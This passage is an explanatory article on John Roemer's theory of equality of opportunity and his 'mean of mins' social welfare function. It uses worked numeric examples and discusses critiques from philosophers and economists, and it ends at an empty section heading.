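# Roemer's theory of equality of opportunity and its expression as a social welfare function

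## What problem was Roemer's theory meant to solve?

John Roemer's theory of equality of opportunity is a theory of distributive justice, which concerns how a society should share out income, health, education and other goods. Roemer, an economist and political scientist at Yale University, divides the influences on a person's success into circumstances, for which society does not hold the person responsible, and effort, for which it does. He considers inequality due to circumstances unjust and inequality due to effort acceptable. Many people have something similar in mind when they talk of a level playing field. Roemer also devised a way to calculate, from data on a population, which of the available policies comes closest to that ideal.

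### Social welfare functions and welfarism

Economists often compare policies with a social welfare function, a rule that gives each social state (a full account of how things turn out for everyone) a number so that a planner can rank the states from worse to better. The utilitarian function gives each state the average welfare of its members, and maximin gives it the welfare of its worst-off member. In a society of two people, suppose policy A would lead to welfare levels of 10 and 30, and policy B to 16 and 20. A utilitarian planner chooses A because its average is 20, against 18 for B, while a maximin planner chooses B because its minimum is 16, against 10 for A. *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice* (Moreno-Ternero and Roemer, 2004) places prioritarian functions, which give the worse off extra weight but not absolute priority, between these two.

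Both planners needed only the four welfare numbers. Their approach is welfarist, meaning that it ranks social states only by how well off the individuals are. Roemer and Trannoy (2013), in *Equality of Opportunity*, classify welfarism as a special case of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. It makes no difference to a welfarist whether the person at 10 grew up in poverty or gambled away an inheritance.

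### The objection from responsibility

Welfarists who care about equality will want to equalise welfare. The philosopher Richard Arneson objected to this with two examples in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989). In the first, two people with the same tastes, abilities and resources gamble for high stakes, and one ends up rich and the other poor. In the second, one person zealously pursues her own welfare while another devotes himself to saving the whales. Arneson argued that no one should insist on restoring equality in either case, because the gap comes from a voluntary choice.

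Another philosopher, G. A. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, illustrated the difficulty with people who turn money into welfare inefficiently. One shops at Fortnum's, an expensive London grocer, because he cannot be bothered to walk to the street market. Another needs costly kidney dialysis. A planner who equalises welfare must give extra money to both. Cohen thought that making other people pay for the shopper's avoidable waste was a kind of exploitation, which egalitarians in particular should condemn. This objection does not apply to the patient, but a planner who looks only at welfare cannot tell the two apart if their welfare is the same.

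The first influential answer came from the American philosopher John Rawls in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Instead of welfare, he proposed distributing primary goods, the means, such as income, that people need whatever plan of life they choose. Once a society has secured civil liberties, he argued, its institutions should give as many primary goods as possible to those who have the fewest. Economists call this maximin applied to primary goods. Rawls left each person responsible for choosing a plan of life and making what they can of their share.

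Rawls defended the principle by asking what rational people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance" that hid their talents, family background and plans of life from them. Roemer and Trannoy think he hid too much, because if people are responsible for their plans of life, those plans are not a matter of luck and there is no reason to hide them. They add that Rawls could reach maximin only by assuming that the people behind the veil were extremely averse to risk, which rationality does not require. He also never settled how to combine the primary goods into a single index.

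### Dworkin's insurance market

In two articles published in 1981, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that justice requires equality of resources. He counted talents, health and family background as resources, along with money, and did not hold people responsible for them. He did hold people responsible for their preferences, so someone with a taste for champagne has no claim to more money than someone who is happy with beer, provided that the champagne drinker identifies with the taste and does not regard it as an addiction.

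Nobody can divide talent equally, however, so Dworkin needed a way to decide how much money should compensate for a lack of it. He imagined each person represented by a soul behind a veil of ignorance thinner than Rawls's. The soul knows the person's preferences, including their attitude to risk, but not which talents and handicaps they will have. Every soul receives the same amount of a currency and can spend it on insurance against bad luck in this "birth lottery". The policies pay out after the lottery, and Dworkin regarded the resulting distribution of wealth as equal.

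Dworkin conjectured that his insurance market would move wealth towards people who were short of talent, but he never wrote it down as a formal model. Roemer built one in 1985 and found that the market could move wealth away from them. Roemer and Trannoy retell the example with two people, Andrea and Bob. Andrea has a fine constitution and gets twice as much welfare from any sum of money as Bob, who has a handicap. They have the same attitude to risk, and each judges a gamble by the average of the square roots of the wealth it might bring. Behind the veil of ignorance, a soul has an even chance of becoming either of them. It can buy a contract that pays one dollar if it becomes Andrea and finance the purchase by selling one that pays a dollar if it becomes Bob, or do the opposite. In equilibrium the contracts have the same price, so a soul can shift wealth between its two possible lives dollar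 for dollar.

Suppose total wealth is 90. Bob gets half as much from money as Andrea does, so a soul treats each dollar in Bob's hands as worth 50 cents in Andrea's.

| Andrea's wealth | Bob's wealth | Average utility for a soul |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | (√60 + √15) / 2 ≈ 5.81 |
| 45 | 45 | (√45 + √22.5) / 2 ≈ 5.73 |
| 30 | 60 | (√30 + √30) / 2 ≈ 5.48 |

The last row shows the division that would make Andrea and Bob equally well off. A rational soul picks the first row, which gives Andrea two-thirds of the wealth, and Roemer and Trannoy show that she ends up with that share however the wealth was initially divided. Andrea gets more welfare than Bob from the same amount of money, and a soul that is only moderately averse to risk prefers to give more to the person who benefits more. If the souls judged gambles by the logarithm of wealth, Andrea and Bob would split the money equally. Bob gets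 the larger share only if the souls are more averse to risk than that.

So Dworkin could make his insurance market compensate Bob by assuming enough aversion to risk, much as Rawls had done. Roemer and Trannoy object that a sound theory should compensate Bob whatever attitude to risk the two people in the example share. When Roemer's example came up at a conference in Halifax in 1985, Dworkin replied that he would not use the insurance device where it gave such "pathological" results. Roemer and Trannoy doubt that this will work, because someone would have to specify in advance which cases are admissible.

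Alternatively, if the veil is a fair procedure and it favours Andrea, perhaps Bob has no claim to compensation. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer take this possibility seriously. They show that the economist John Harsanyi's version of the veil, once they add the information needed to compare one person's welfare with another's, can also transfer wealth to the better off. They accept that the veil is impartial but hold that justice also requires solidarity. They admit that they have no argument for this requirement, so the case against the veil persuades only readers who already believe that society owes Bob something.

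In a more ambitious argument from the same period, Roemer (1985) claimed in *Equality of Talent* that the only coherent conception of resource equality implies equality of welfare. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, answered a related paper in which Roemer derived such a result from a set of axioms. One axiom required a planner to treat two distribution problems alike whenever they had the same consequences for utility, even if the goods were different. Scanlon replied that only a welfarist has a reason to accept this axiom, but he agreed with Roemer's conclusion that principles of justice must take into account which goods a society is distributing. Roemer's later theory does so by having the planner first name a particular good, such as wages or years of life.

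### Arneson and Cohen in 1989

Arneson and Cohen both kept Dworkin's concern with responsibility but dropped his insurance market. Arneson proposed equal opportunity for welfare. He modeled each person entering adulthood as facing a decision tree whose branches are all the lives they might lead, each with an expected level of preference satisfaction. Opportunities are equal when everyone's best option is worth the same, everyone's second-best option is worth the same, and so on. Arneson added that people differ in how well they can navigate the tree, and that the options must make up for these differences unless people are responsible for them. Any inequality that then results from voluntary choice is acceptable.

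Cohen objected to where Dworkin drew the line of responsibility. He argued that egalitarians should distinguish between choice and luck, and that some preferences are themselves a matter of luck. For example, a child may grow up poor, attend a school that lacks the means to teach her, find it hard to succeed there, and come to dislike education. As an adult she earns little and does not regret her dislike of school. Roemer and Trannoy suppose that Dworkin would hold her responsible for her low wage because the preference is hers, while Cohen would not. Cohen called his own ideal equal access to advantage, where "advantage" includes welfare and other goods.

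Neither Arneson nor Cohen offered a procedure that a government could follow. Arneson's decision trees would require a forecast of every life open to every citizen, and Cohen worked mainly through examples. Roemer set out to fill this gap. Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, credits Dworkin with the basic structure, in which an egalitarian separates the attributes for which it is right to hold a person accountable from those for which it is not. Once a society has done this sorting, Roemer's theory requires only data on how people in different circumstances actually fare, not a thought experiment about souls behind a veil of ignorance.

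### Five words

Roemer describes his theory as a language of five words: objective, circumstance, type, effort and policy. An example adapted from his 2002 paper shows what they mean.

Suppose an education ministry wants to equalise opportunities for earning a good wage. The adult wage is the objective, the outcome whose distribution the ministry judges. The objective need not be a measure of utility. The ministry treats parents' education as a circumstance, an influence on wages for which it will not hold children responsible. Children whose parents have the same level of education form a type. In a simple version there are two types, the children of graduates and the children of parents who left school early.

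Within each type, some children stay at school longer than others and earn more later. Effort in this example is years of schooling, for which the ministry does hold children responsible. But as Cohen's case suggests, how long children stay at school depends partly on their parents, so Roemer measures effort by a child's rank in years of schooling among children of the same type. Policy is what the ministry controls, here its spending per pupil, which may differ between neighbourhoods. The aim is for children who made the same effort to earn the same wage, whatever their parents' education. Roemer expects this to require more spending per pupil in disadvantaged neighbourhoods.

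Real applications can use finer types. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer combines family income, sex, race, a rural or urban background and IQ into 128 types, or about 8,000 people per type in a population of a million. He leaves each society to decide which facts belong on the list. Roemer and Trannoy call this approach political rather than metaphysical, because a government can apply it without first solving the problem of free will.

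Roemer first proposed the method in a 1993 article and developed it in a 1998 book, *Equality of Opportunity*. In the 2002 paper he restated it and reported on attempts to apply it to data, and in a 2012 paper he compared it with other economists' approaches.

### Why an ideal of equality is not enough

The ministry still has to choose a policy, and the ideal that wages should not depend on parents' education is a poor guide by itself. Suppose the ministry can afford any one of three spending plans, which would lead to the following hourly wages (the figures are invented).

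| Plan | Little effort: parents left school early | Little effort: graduate parents | Much effort: parents left school early | Much effort: graduate parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 13 | 19 | 24 | 27 |

Only plan 1 fully achieves equality of opportunity, but it leaves everyone worse off than either of the other plans would. Roemer does not want equality of that kind. For example, he would have the state hire more teachers so that every child has someone to read to them, and he rejects taxing parents who read to their children.

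That leaves plans 2 and 3, and neither is equal. Disadvantaged children who make little effort do better under plan 2, while those who make much effort do better under plan 3. When there are many degrees of effort, the policy that is best for the disadvantaged at one degree will generally not be best for them at another. Roemer concluded in 2002 that the planner needs "some compromise approach", which means a function that turns each policy's pattern of outcomes into a single number for the planner to maximise. The function he has usually chosen takes the lowest outcome that any type has at each degree of effort and averages these lowest outcomes across all degrees.

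## How can effort be compared between people whose circumstances differ?

Roemer's objective compares people who made the same degree of effort, so a planner needs a way to measure effort. Circumstances influence how much effort people make, as well as what they gain from it, so the natural measure, an amount such as years of schooling or hours of study, partly reflects circumstances. In his 2002 paper, Roemer imagines schools spending $5,000 per pupil on both upper-middle-class and poor children, and he expects the two groups to stay in school for different lengths of time. A planner who compared years of schooling directly would blame the poor children for part of the effect of their poverty.

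### Ranks instead of amounts

Roemer observes that no individual is responsible for the distribution of effort within a type. A pupil decides how long to stay at school, but not how long other children from similar homes stay. If society does not hold her responsible for belonging to her type, he argues, it should not hold her responsible for belonging to a type in which most people leave early. He therefore treats two people from different types as having tried equally hard if they have the same rank in their own type's distribution of effort.

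In symbols, let F_t(e, φ) be the share of type t whose effort is e or less under policy φ. A member of that type who makes effort e then has the degree of effort

p = F_t(e, φ).

Suppose, as Roemer does, that effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. Someone with an effort of 1.25 is at the top of the disadvantaged type (p = 1) but only a quarter of the way up the advantaged type (p = 0.25). Roemer concludes that the disadvantaged person tried very hard and the advantaged person did not. Likewise, an effort of 0.75 in the disadvantaged type matches an effort of 1.5 in the advantaged type because both are in the middle of their type, although nobody in the advantaged type has an effort as low as 0.75.

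Roemer's 1993 article applied the idea to smoking. Suppose the typical sixty-year-old steelworker has smoked for 30 years and the typical professor of the same age for 8. These two smokers are both in the middle of their types, so Roemer holds them equally responsible, and if both fall ill, they have the same claim to help. A professor who has smoked for 30 years has a weaker claim than a steelworker who has smoked as long, because few professors do.

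### Reading effort from outcomes

Governments often have no record of effort at all. Ramos and Van de gaer (2012), in *Empirical Approaches to Inequality of Opportunity*, name this as one of the main difficulties for researchers, along with the fact that the efforts they do observe are correlated with circumstances. Roemer showed in 1993 that a planner can do without such records by making three assumptions:

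1. A person's degree of effort is his or her rank in the effort distribution of the type.
2. Effort accounts for all differences in outcome between people of the same type who face the same policy.
3. Within a type, more effort always leads to a better outcome.

To see how they work, take someone of type t who makes effort e and earns the wage u_t(e, φ). Because more effort always leads to a higher wage, the members of the type who earn no more than this person are exactly the members who make no more effort. Let G_t(x, φ) be the share of type t that earns x or less. Then

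G_t(u_t(e, φ), φ) = F_t(e, φ) = p.

A person has the same rank in their type's wage distribution as in its effort distribution. The wage at rank p is v_t(p, φ), and a share p of type t earns that wage or less under policy φ. If 60% of the children of early school-leavers earn 15 an hour or less, then v_t(0.6, φ) is 15, whatever mixture of schooling, overtime and job-hunting produced that wage. The planner therefore needs to know only the wage distribution within each type under each policy.

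Ramos and Van de gaer call this step the Roemer Identification Assumption. It depends on choices about what to count as effort. Effort usually has many components, and Roemer suggests combining them into one index, with weights estimated from their effect on the outcome. Economists may object to the claim that more effort always improves the outcome, since they normally assume that work reduces utility. Roemer replies that when the outcome is utility, effort should be measured by industriousness rather than hours of work. Industriousness is a feature of people's preferences that leads some to work more than others and, other things equal, to end up better off.

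The claim also fails when people work hard at something that does not raise their wages. A student who spends years preparing for an exam that no employer values will have a low wage and therefore a low rank. Roemer does not consider this kind of effort.

The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Norman Daniels have objected that tests of responsibility are intrusive and demeaning. Because Roemer's planner works with distributions, officials do not have to judge each citizen's character. Roemer answers in his 2023–24 paper that a health ministry can give everyone with the same disease the same treatment and still consider equality of opportunity when deciding how much to spend on each disease. If the ministry needs private information about patients' habits, it can collect it from a small random sample.

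### Direct and indirect effects

Circumstances can affect an outcome directly, when people who make the same effort get different results, or indirectly, by changing how much effort people make. Roemer (2009), in *How to equalize opportunities*, describes a hypothetical society with both effects. It has two types, the Rich and the Poor, and measures effort by the quality of a person's lifestyle, q. Among the Poor, q is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and among the Rich, from 0.5 to 1.5. In both types, the probability of getting cancer is 1 − 2q/3. Only the Poor can catch tuberculosis, with probability 1 − q/3.

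Poverty raises the risk of tuberculosis directly, since a poor person runs a risk that a rich person with the same lifestyle does not. Its effect on cancer is indirect. Poor and rich people with the same lifestyle have the same risk of cancer, but the median member of the Poor has a lifestyle of 0.5 and a risk of two in three, while the median member of the Rich has a lifestyle of 1 and a risk of one in three. A planner who compares people with the same rank within their groups attributes this whole gap to circumstances, whereas one who compared people with the same lifestyle would find nothing unjust about cancer in this society.

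Anders Björklund, Markus Jäntti and Roemer tried to separate such influences in data on the long-run incomes of Swedish men born between 1955 and 1967. They divided the men into 1,152 types by their parents' income and education, the structure of the family they grew up in, and their own IQ and body mass index. They then predicted each man's income from these circumstances. The difference between a man's actual and predicted income reflects his effort, but these differences vary more in some types than in others. They treated the unequal spread as an indirect effect of circumstances, rescaled the differences so that every type had the same spread, and used the results as a measure of autonomous effort. Comparing men by this measure is equivalent to comparing their ranks within their types if the distributions in all types have the same shape.

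In this decomposition, autonomous effort accounted for 73.8% of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of it. IQ accounted for 11.8%, parental income for 7.4% and the indirect effect for 3.4%, which leaves 3.6% for the other circumstances.

The study's indirect effect of 3.4% covers only differences in the spread of effort, which are part of the influence of circumstances on effort. If richer parents lead their sons to work harder on average, the prediction already includes this, so it counts toward the 7.4% for parental income. An egalitarian planner need not separate the direct and indirect effects any further, because Roemer wants to compensate people for both.

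### Average differences and responsibility for preferences

A planner who compares ranks excuses every average difference in effort between types. Hild and Voorhoeve (2001), in *Roemer on Equality of Opportunity*, object that when the factors for which society wants to hold people responsible are correlated with those for which it does not, this method mixes up the two. Suppose farmers' children tend to live far from a school, which is nobody's fault, and to have a taste for outdoor work, for which their society holds them responsible. They leave school earlier for both reasons. A planner who compares ranks will attribute the whole average difference to circumstances, including the part due to taste.

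Roemer defends comparing people's ranks within their types on the grounds that effort depends on beliefs and preferences, which circumstances determine "to a large extent". But comparing ranks removes the whole average difference between types, including any part that circumstances did not determine. In his 2023–24 paper he adds a condition. He imagines Jack, a white man from an advantaged background, and Jill, a black woman from a disadvantaged one, each at the 60th centile of income in their type. He judges that they made the same degree of effort even if Jack studied for many more hours, but only if there is a causal theory of why Jill's circumstances made it harder for her to study. This condition excludes differences that are merely correlated with a person's background. However, if a planner's theory explains only half of the gap between types, comparing ranks still removes all of it.

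On the other hand, someone who wants to hold farmers' children responsible for the rest of the gap has to explain what causes it. In a type of several thousand people, chance will not make the average member much less diligent than the average member of another type. A shared culture might, but children do not choose the culture they grow up in. Roemer's critic therefore has to say that people can be responsible for a preference their upbringing gave them.

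Dworkin held people responsible for any taste they identify with. Cohen disagreed, arguing that people deserve compensation for expensive tastes with certain unchosen causes, such as a kind of brain injury that makes people crave expensive food. Roemer's measure falls between the two positions. Take Cohen's case of the poor child who comes to dislike school. If her dislike is typical of children like her, she is in the middle of her type, and society should make sure she earns as much as someone in the middle of a privileged type. If she dislikes school more than most of them do, society does not compensate her for the extra dislike, although that too may have a cause she did not choose.

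Other economists have stayed closer to Dworkin's view. In a 2012 exchange with Roemer, Marc Fleurbaey emphasised respect for individual preferences as a guide to how society should reward effort, and responded to Roemer's objection to holding people responsible for their preferences.

The political theorist David Jenkins, in *Effort as Responsibility*, has another concern about comparing ranks across types. He imagines two students at the same low centile of their types, one from a poor area with few jobs and the other at a leading private school. Roemer's measure gives them the same degree of effort, but losing heart because there are no jobs differs from coasting when the future is secure. Jenkins accepts that a planner with enough data could count the experience of injustice as a circumstance, but he doubts that society should treat how a person copes with injustice as part of her background.

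Even if neither Jack nor Jill is responsible for the gap between their types, it may not follow that they should have equal incomes. In *Justice, Luck, and Knowledge*, the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that removing the influence of luck would mean giving people what they are responsible for, and that nobody is responsible for an equal share either. Times Higher Education's review, *Just deserts come with a topping of luck*, found this insight significant but noted that most luck egalitarians do not base equality on the removal of luck. Metapsychology's review added that Roemer uses the word "luck" in a different sense from Hurley, so it is hard to tell how much of her criticism applies to him. It would apply to an attempt to derive equality from the absence of responsibility alone, but Roemer's case for sharing also depends on the requirement of solidarity.

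### Luck and missing circumstances

The assumption that effort explains all differences within a type is false. Two graduates with the same background and diligence may earn different wages because one applied on the day a good job came up. Roemer acknowledged in a 2002 footnote that his method was "wanting" because it does not distinguish luck from effort. Jenkins makes this a main objection. He argues that chance affects people's lives so much that the division between effort and circumstance loses much of its usefulness, and that even the extra effort of someone who overcomes injustice may be partly due to luck.

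In 2023–24 Roemer wrote that the only way to deal with luck of this kind was to measure more circumstances. This helps when the luck was a lasting advantage that researchers could have recorded, such as a talent or a well-connected uncle, but not when a job happened to come up on the right day, because such accidents also happen among people with identical circumstances.

Circumstances that researchers fail to record create a similar problem. If a planner sorts people only by their parents' social class, any advantage due to talent, sex or race within a class will look like effort. A planner designing an income tax who also sorts people by IQ will count part of that apparent effort as circumstance. Ramos and Van de gaer find that missing circumstances typically lead researchers to underestimate inequality of opportunity. Roemer accepts this and calls his assumption conservative, in the political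 sense that it probably attributes too much to effort. He argues that the policies he computes therefore do less for disadvantaged types than they should.

The Swedish figure of 73.8% for autonomous effort is better read as an upper limit on effort's share than as an estimate, because it includes luck, errors in the data and every circumstance the study left out, even though the study used more than a thousand types. Jenkins suggests that the figure may also be high because Sweden was already a relatively equal society. One response, which Roemer later adopted, is to tolerate less inequality between ranks when some circumstances may be missing.

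### How finely should a society divide people into types?

A person's degree of effort depends on the type to which the planner assigns them. Suppose that four children of early school-leavers come from the countryside and earn 8, 10, 12 and 14 an hour, and four come from the city and earn 13, 15, 17 and 19. If all eight form one type, the country child who earns 14 is fifth from the bottom, with a rank of 5/8, and the city child who earns 13 is fourth, with a rank of 4/8, so they seem to have made similar effort. If the planner puts country and city children in separate types, the same country child ranks at the top of one type and the same city child at the bottom of the other.

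If a planner put the whole population into a single type, everyone would count as having the same circumstances, and opportunities would be equal by definition. Roemer points out in his 2009 paper that making every person a separate type would instead leave no room for effort, so the planner would regard every inequality as unjust.

The size of the data set limits how finely a researcher can divide a population into types, because a type with only a few members has no meaningful distribution. According to Roemer's 2023–24 paper, Sweden's register of residents lets researchers distinguish more than a thousand types. Data from the United States and the United Kingdom are also very good, but no developing country has data that allow a fine division. Comparisons between countries can therefore be misleading. If one country records ten circumstances and another records two, the second may appear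 to have more equal opportunities only because its data cover fewer circumstances.

Roemer sees these difficulties as normal for social science. Philosophers often invent cases in which a missing circumstance makes an unlucky person look lazy, and he replies that no statistical work could meet the standard they set for his theory. Policy makers want to be approximately right for large groups. Even a short list of circumstances can justify action, since he found that parents' education alone implied much more generous spending on disadvantaged pupils than most countries provide. That is a good reply to someone who would do nothing until the list was complete, but it is less help to a person whose own rank is wrong, at least under a policy that depends on individual effort rather than only on type.

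### Free will

If every action has a cause outside a person's control, a complete list of circumstances would explain all differences in outcome, and nobody would be responsible for anything. Roemer avoids this problem by letting each society choose its list, which his planner applies without judging whether it is correct. When he called the theory "pragmatic" in 1993, he meant that the planner has no moral theory of responsibility of her own.

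However, a society can decide badly what counts as a circumstance. Knight, in *Justice and the Grey Box of Responsibility*, argues that the response to an act may be unjust even if the act meets all of a society's conditions for responsibility, because those conditions may be insufficient. Suppose a society regards women's low wages as the result of free choices and so leaves sex off its list of circumstances. Roemer's planner would then count the difference between men and women as a difference in effort and not correct it. Roemer thinks the theory still helps critics of such a society, because it lets them say precisely that its list of circumstances is too short. He also expects societies to hold people responsible for fewer things as social scientists learn more about the causes of behaviour.

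Roemer, like Scanlon, is a compatibilist, someone who believes that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have physical causes. He generally holds people responsible for what they do after calm, conscious thought. A few years ago, a collaborator on a study of several countries proposed treating brain scans as circumstances, and Roemer strongly opposed it. He argued that every action has a corresponding brain state, so finding one does not show whether the person was responsible.

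However, compatibilism alone does not justify the use of ranks. Jill may have thought calmly about whether to keep studying and decided to stop. She is responsible for that decision by the test of calm thought, but the rank measure excuses her to the extent that other people in her type did the same. To reconcile the two, Roemer has to say that a society may sometimes excuse people for deliberate choices once it knows how circumstances shaped them.

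Roemer does not apply the test of calm thought to children. He proposes an age of consent, perhaps 16, below which a person is not responsible for anything, so everything a child has done by then counts as a circumstance. This fits awkwardly with his standard example, in which the planner treats years of schooling as effort, because many of the decisions that determine how far a pupil goes are made before 16. Adults would also be responsible for much less of what they earn, since a person's record at 16 may severely limit their earnings at 30. Roemer does not think this is a reason to lower the age. He would have the state spend more on early childhood, so that nearly all children reach 16 with good skills, and compensate those who do not when they are adults.

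## What does Roemer ask a planner to maximise?

The planner first estimates v_t(p, φ), the outcome of a member of type t at rank p under policy φ. She then needs a rule for choosing among policies that leave some inequality between types, as the education ministry's plans 2 and 3 do.

### One rank at a time

Roemer (2000), in *Equalizing Opportunities for Human Development (in One Country)*, builds the rule by starting with a single rank. Suppose the planner cares only about people in the middle of their types. Roemer has her raise the lowest of their outcomes as far as the budget allows. At rank p, she chooses the policy φ that maximises

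min_t v_t(p, φ),

where min_t means the lowest value among all types. This is the maximin rule, but she applies it only to people who made the same degree of effort.

For example, suppose a society has two types of equal size, A and B, and each type has equal numbers of people at a low, a middle and a high rank. The planner can choose among four policies, with the following outcomes. The figures are invented and could be incomes in thousands of dollars.

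| Policy | Type A (low, middle, high rank) | Type B (low, middle, high rank) | Lowest outcome at each rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 6 | 10, 14, 18 | 2, 4, 6 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 |
| 4 | 1, 5, 18 | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 5, 9 |

A planner who cared only about the low rank would choose policy 2, because nobody at that rank would have less than 5. If she cared only about the middle rank or only about the high rank, she would choose policy 3. No policy is best at all three ranks, so she has to compromise.

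### Averaging over ranks

Roemer's compromise is to weight each rank by the number of people in it. Every rank contains the same share of the population, so the weights are equal and the planner can take a simple average. She chooses the policy that maximises

∫₀¹ min_t v_t(p, φ) dp.

The integral is the mean of mins, which is the average, over all ranks from 0 to 1, of the lowest outcome at each rank. With only three ranks, the planner averages the lowest outcomes at those ranks, so policy 4 scores (1 + 5 + 9) / 3 = 5.

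In the same notation, a utilitarian planner maximises the average outcome of the whole population, Σ_t f_t ∫₀¹ v_t(p, φ) dp, where f_t is the share of the population in type t. A maximin planner maximises the lowest value of v_t(p, φ) across all types and ranks.

| Policy | Average outcome | Lowest outcome | Mean of mins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

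The utilitarian chooses policy 1, the maximin planner policy 2 and Roemer's planner policy 3. Policy 1 has the highest average because type B does so well, but B's outcomes do not affect the mean of mins, since type A has the lower outcome at every rank. Policies 2 and 3 each leave the two types equally well off, so the choice between them depends only on how Roemer's planner adds up outcomes across ranks. Under policy 3, people at the low rank get 1 less than under policy 2, while those at the middle and high ranks get 1 and 3 more.

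Roemer describes his objective as "egalitarian across types, but utilitarian across effort levels". If two people differ only in their circumstances, the planner gives absolute priority to the worse off. If they differ in effort, she counts a gain to either equally, even if one is much poorer.

In a footnote to the 2002 paper, Roemer mentioned two other reasonable compromises besides averaging and said that he had no strong preference among them. The planner could find the best policy for each rank and then average the policies, which makes sense if they are sums of money but not if they are, say, different sites for a school. Or she could maximise the average outcome of the type whose average is lowest, as the economist Dirk Van de gaer had proposed in 1993. Roemer added that one approach is sometimes easier to compute than the others.

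Roemer and Trannoy compare the objective with utilitarianism in an imaginary society of Rich and Poor, where only the Poor can catch tuberculosis. A quarter of the population is poor, and the health ministry has $3,000 per person to spend on treating cancer and tuberculosis. A utilitarian ministry would spend $1,915 on each case of cancer and $10,571 on each case of tuberculosis. A ministry that maximised the mean of mins would spend $686 and $13,027. Treatment is so effective at these sums that the choice of policy makes very little difference. The Rich outlive the Poor by about eleven days on average under the utilitarian policy and by about a week under Roemer's.

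Roemer and Trannoy argue that both policies are Pareto efficient, because under either one the ministry cannot lengthen some people's lives without shortening others'. Economists might call only the utilitarian policy efficient, since it gives the population the longest average life, but Roemer and Trannoy think this treats one social objective as a neutral standard.

### The area under the lower envelope

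Roemer's objective can be shown on a graph with rank on the horizontal axis, the outcome on the vertical axis, and one curve for each type. Every curve slopes upward, because people at higher ranks have better outcomes. The lower envelope, L(p, φ) = min_t v_t(p, φ), follows whichever curve is lowest at each rank. The mean of mins is the area under this envelope, and the planner chooses the policy that maximises it.

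Under policy 1, type A has the lowest outcome at every rank, so the lower envelope is A's curve and the mean of mins is A's average outcome. Under policy 4 the curves cross, so the envelope follows A at the low and middle ranks and B at the high rank. A's hardest workers earn 18, but the score counts only the 9 that B's hardest workers earn.

Roemer expects the curves to cross under the best policy too. As long as one type is below the others at every rank, a planner who can move money between types can usually raise the whole envelope by giving that type more. She has a reason to stop only when that type catches up with another at some rank.

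The planner can also work directly with G_t(x, φ), the share of type t whose outcome is x or less. Its inverse, G_t⁻¹(p, φ), is the outcome at rank p, so she maximises

∫₀¹ min_t G_t⁻¹(p, φ) dp.

On a graph with outcomes on the horizontal axis and population shares on the vertical axis, the curve of a disadvantaged type lies to the left, because more of its members have low outcomes. The planner maximises the area between the vertical axis and whichever curve is leftmost at each height, up to a height of 1.

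The mean of mins is the average wage of an imaginary population that earns, at each rank, what the worst-off type earns at that rank. To find this population's wage distribution, the planner looks at each wage and takes the largest share of any type that earns that wage or less. For example, if 60% of the children of early school-leavers and 30% of the children of graduates earn 15 an hour or less, the planner uses 60%.

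### From one type to a type for every person

The choice of policy depends on how finely the planner divides people into types. Suppose the six figures for each of the four policies are the outcomes of six people. If society recognises no circumstances, all six form a single type. Each rank then has only one outcome, so the mean of mins is the utilitarian average, and the planner chooses policy 1.

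At the other extreme, each person could be a separate type. Someone alone in a type occupies every rank in it, so their curve is flat. The lower envelope is then the poorest person's curve, and the planner chooses policy 2, as a maximin planner would. With the original two types, she chooses policy 3. Roemer pointed out both extremes in 2009.

Dividing a type can lower the mean of mins but never raise it. The share of a type that earns 15 or less is an average of the shares in its parts, so at least one part has a share at least as large, and the planner uses the largest share among the types. For any policy, the mean of mins therefore lies between the lowest outcome in the population and the average outcome.

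In 2000 Roemer made the stronger claim that the policy his planner recommends is always less egalitarian than the maximin planner's and more egalitarian than the utilitarian's. This does not follow. Each policy's mean of mins lies between its maximin and utilitarian scores, but the three planners may still rank the policies quite differently. In 2002 he said only that his policy "generally" takes a middling position.

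### Where the size of a type matters

The population shares f_t appear in the utilitarian formula but not in the mean of mins. If a type that makes up 1% of the population has the lowest outcome at some rank, the planner gives that outcome the same weight as she would if the type made up 60%.

The sizes of types still affect her choice, because they determine what she can afford. Suppose an education ministry has a fixed budget and wants to spend $1,000 more on each pupil of type A. If half of all pupils belong to type A, it must spend $1,000 less on each of the others. If only a tenth do, it must spend about $111 less. Helping a small type costs little in total, so Roemer's planner may spend a great deal on each of its members.

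Roemer therefore warns against treating a type's subsidy as a measure of its disadvantage. In his work on American schools with the economist Julian Betts, the policy that maximised the mean of mins spent more on black pupils with better-educated parents than on white pupils with less-educated parents. Because there were only about a quarter as many of these black pupils, he did not conclude that they were more disadvantaged.

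### Raising the lowest outcomes or narrowing the gaps

Roemer sometimes describes his aim as making the distributions of outcomes in different types as equal as possible. This aim differs from maximising the mean of mins. Policies 2 and 3 both make the two distributions identical, so a planner who wanted only to narrow the gap between types would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

Suppose a new technology could replace policy 3 with one under which A has 5, 8 and 11 and B has 8, 12 and 16. The new policy would open a gap between types that were equal before, but Roemer's planner would adopt it because the mean of mins would rise from 7 to 8. If she started from policy 1 and cut B's outcomes to match A's, she would close every gap, but the mean of mins would stay at 4.

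Not all egalitarians would accept this. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff has discussed the idea that a society might remove an inequality caused by discrimination, even at the victims' expense, to show that discrimination is unacceptable. Roemer's planner would never do so, because she wants to help people in disadvantaged types and cares about closing the gap between them and others only if that would make them better off.

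Roemer and Trannoy still treat the vertical distance between the curves as a measure of how unequal opportunities are under a given policy. So one country may have less inequality of opportunity than another but also a lower mean of mins.

### Hild and Voorhoeve's objection

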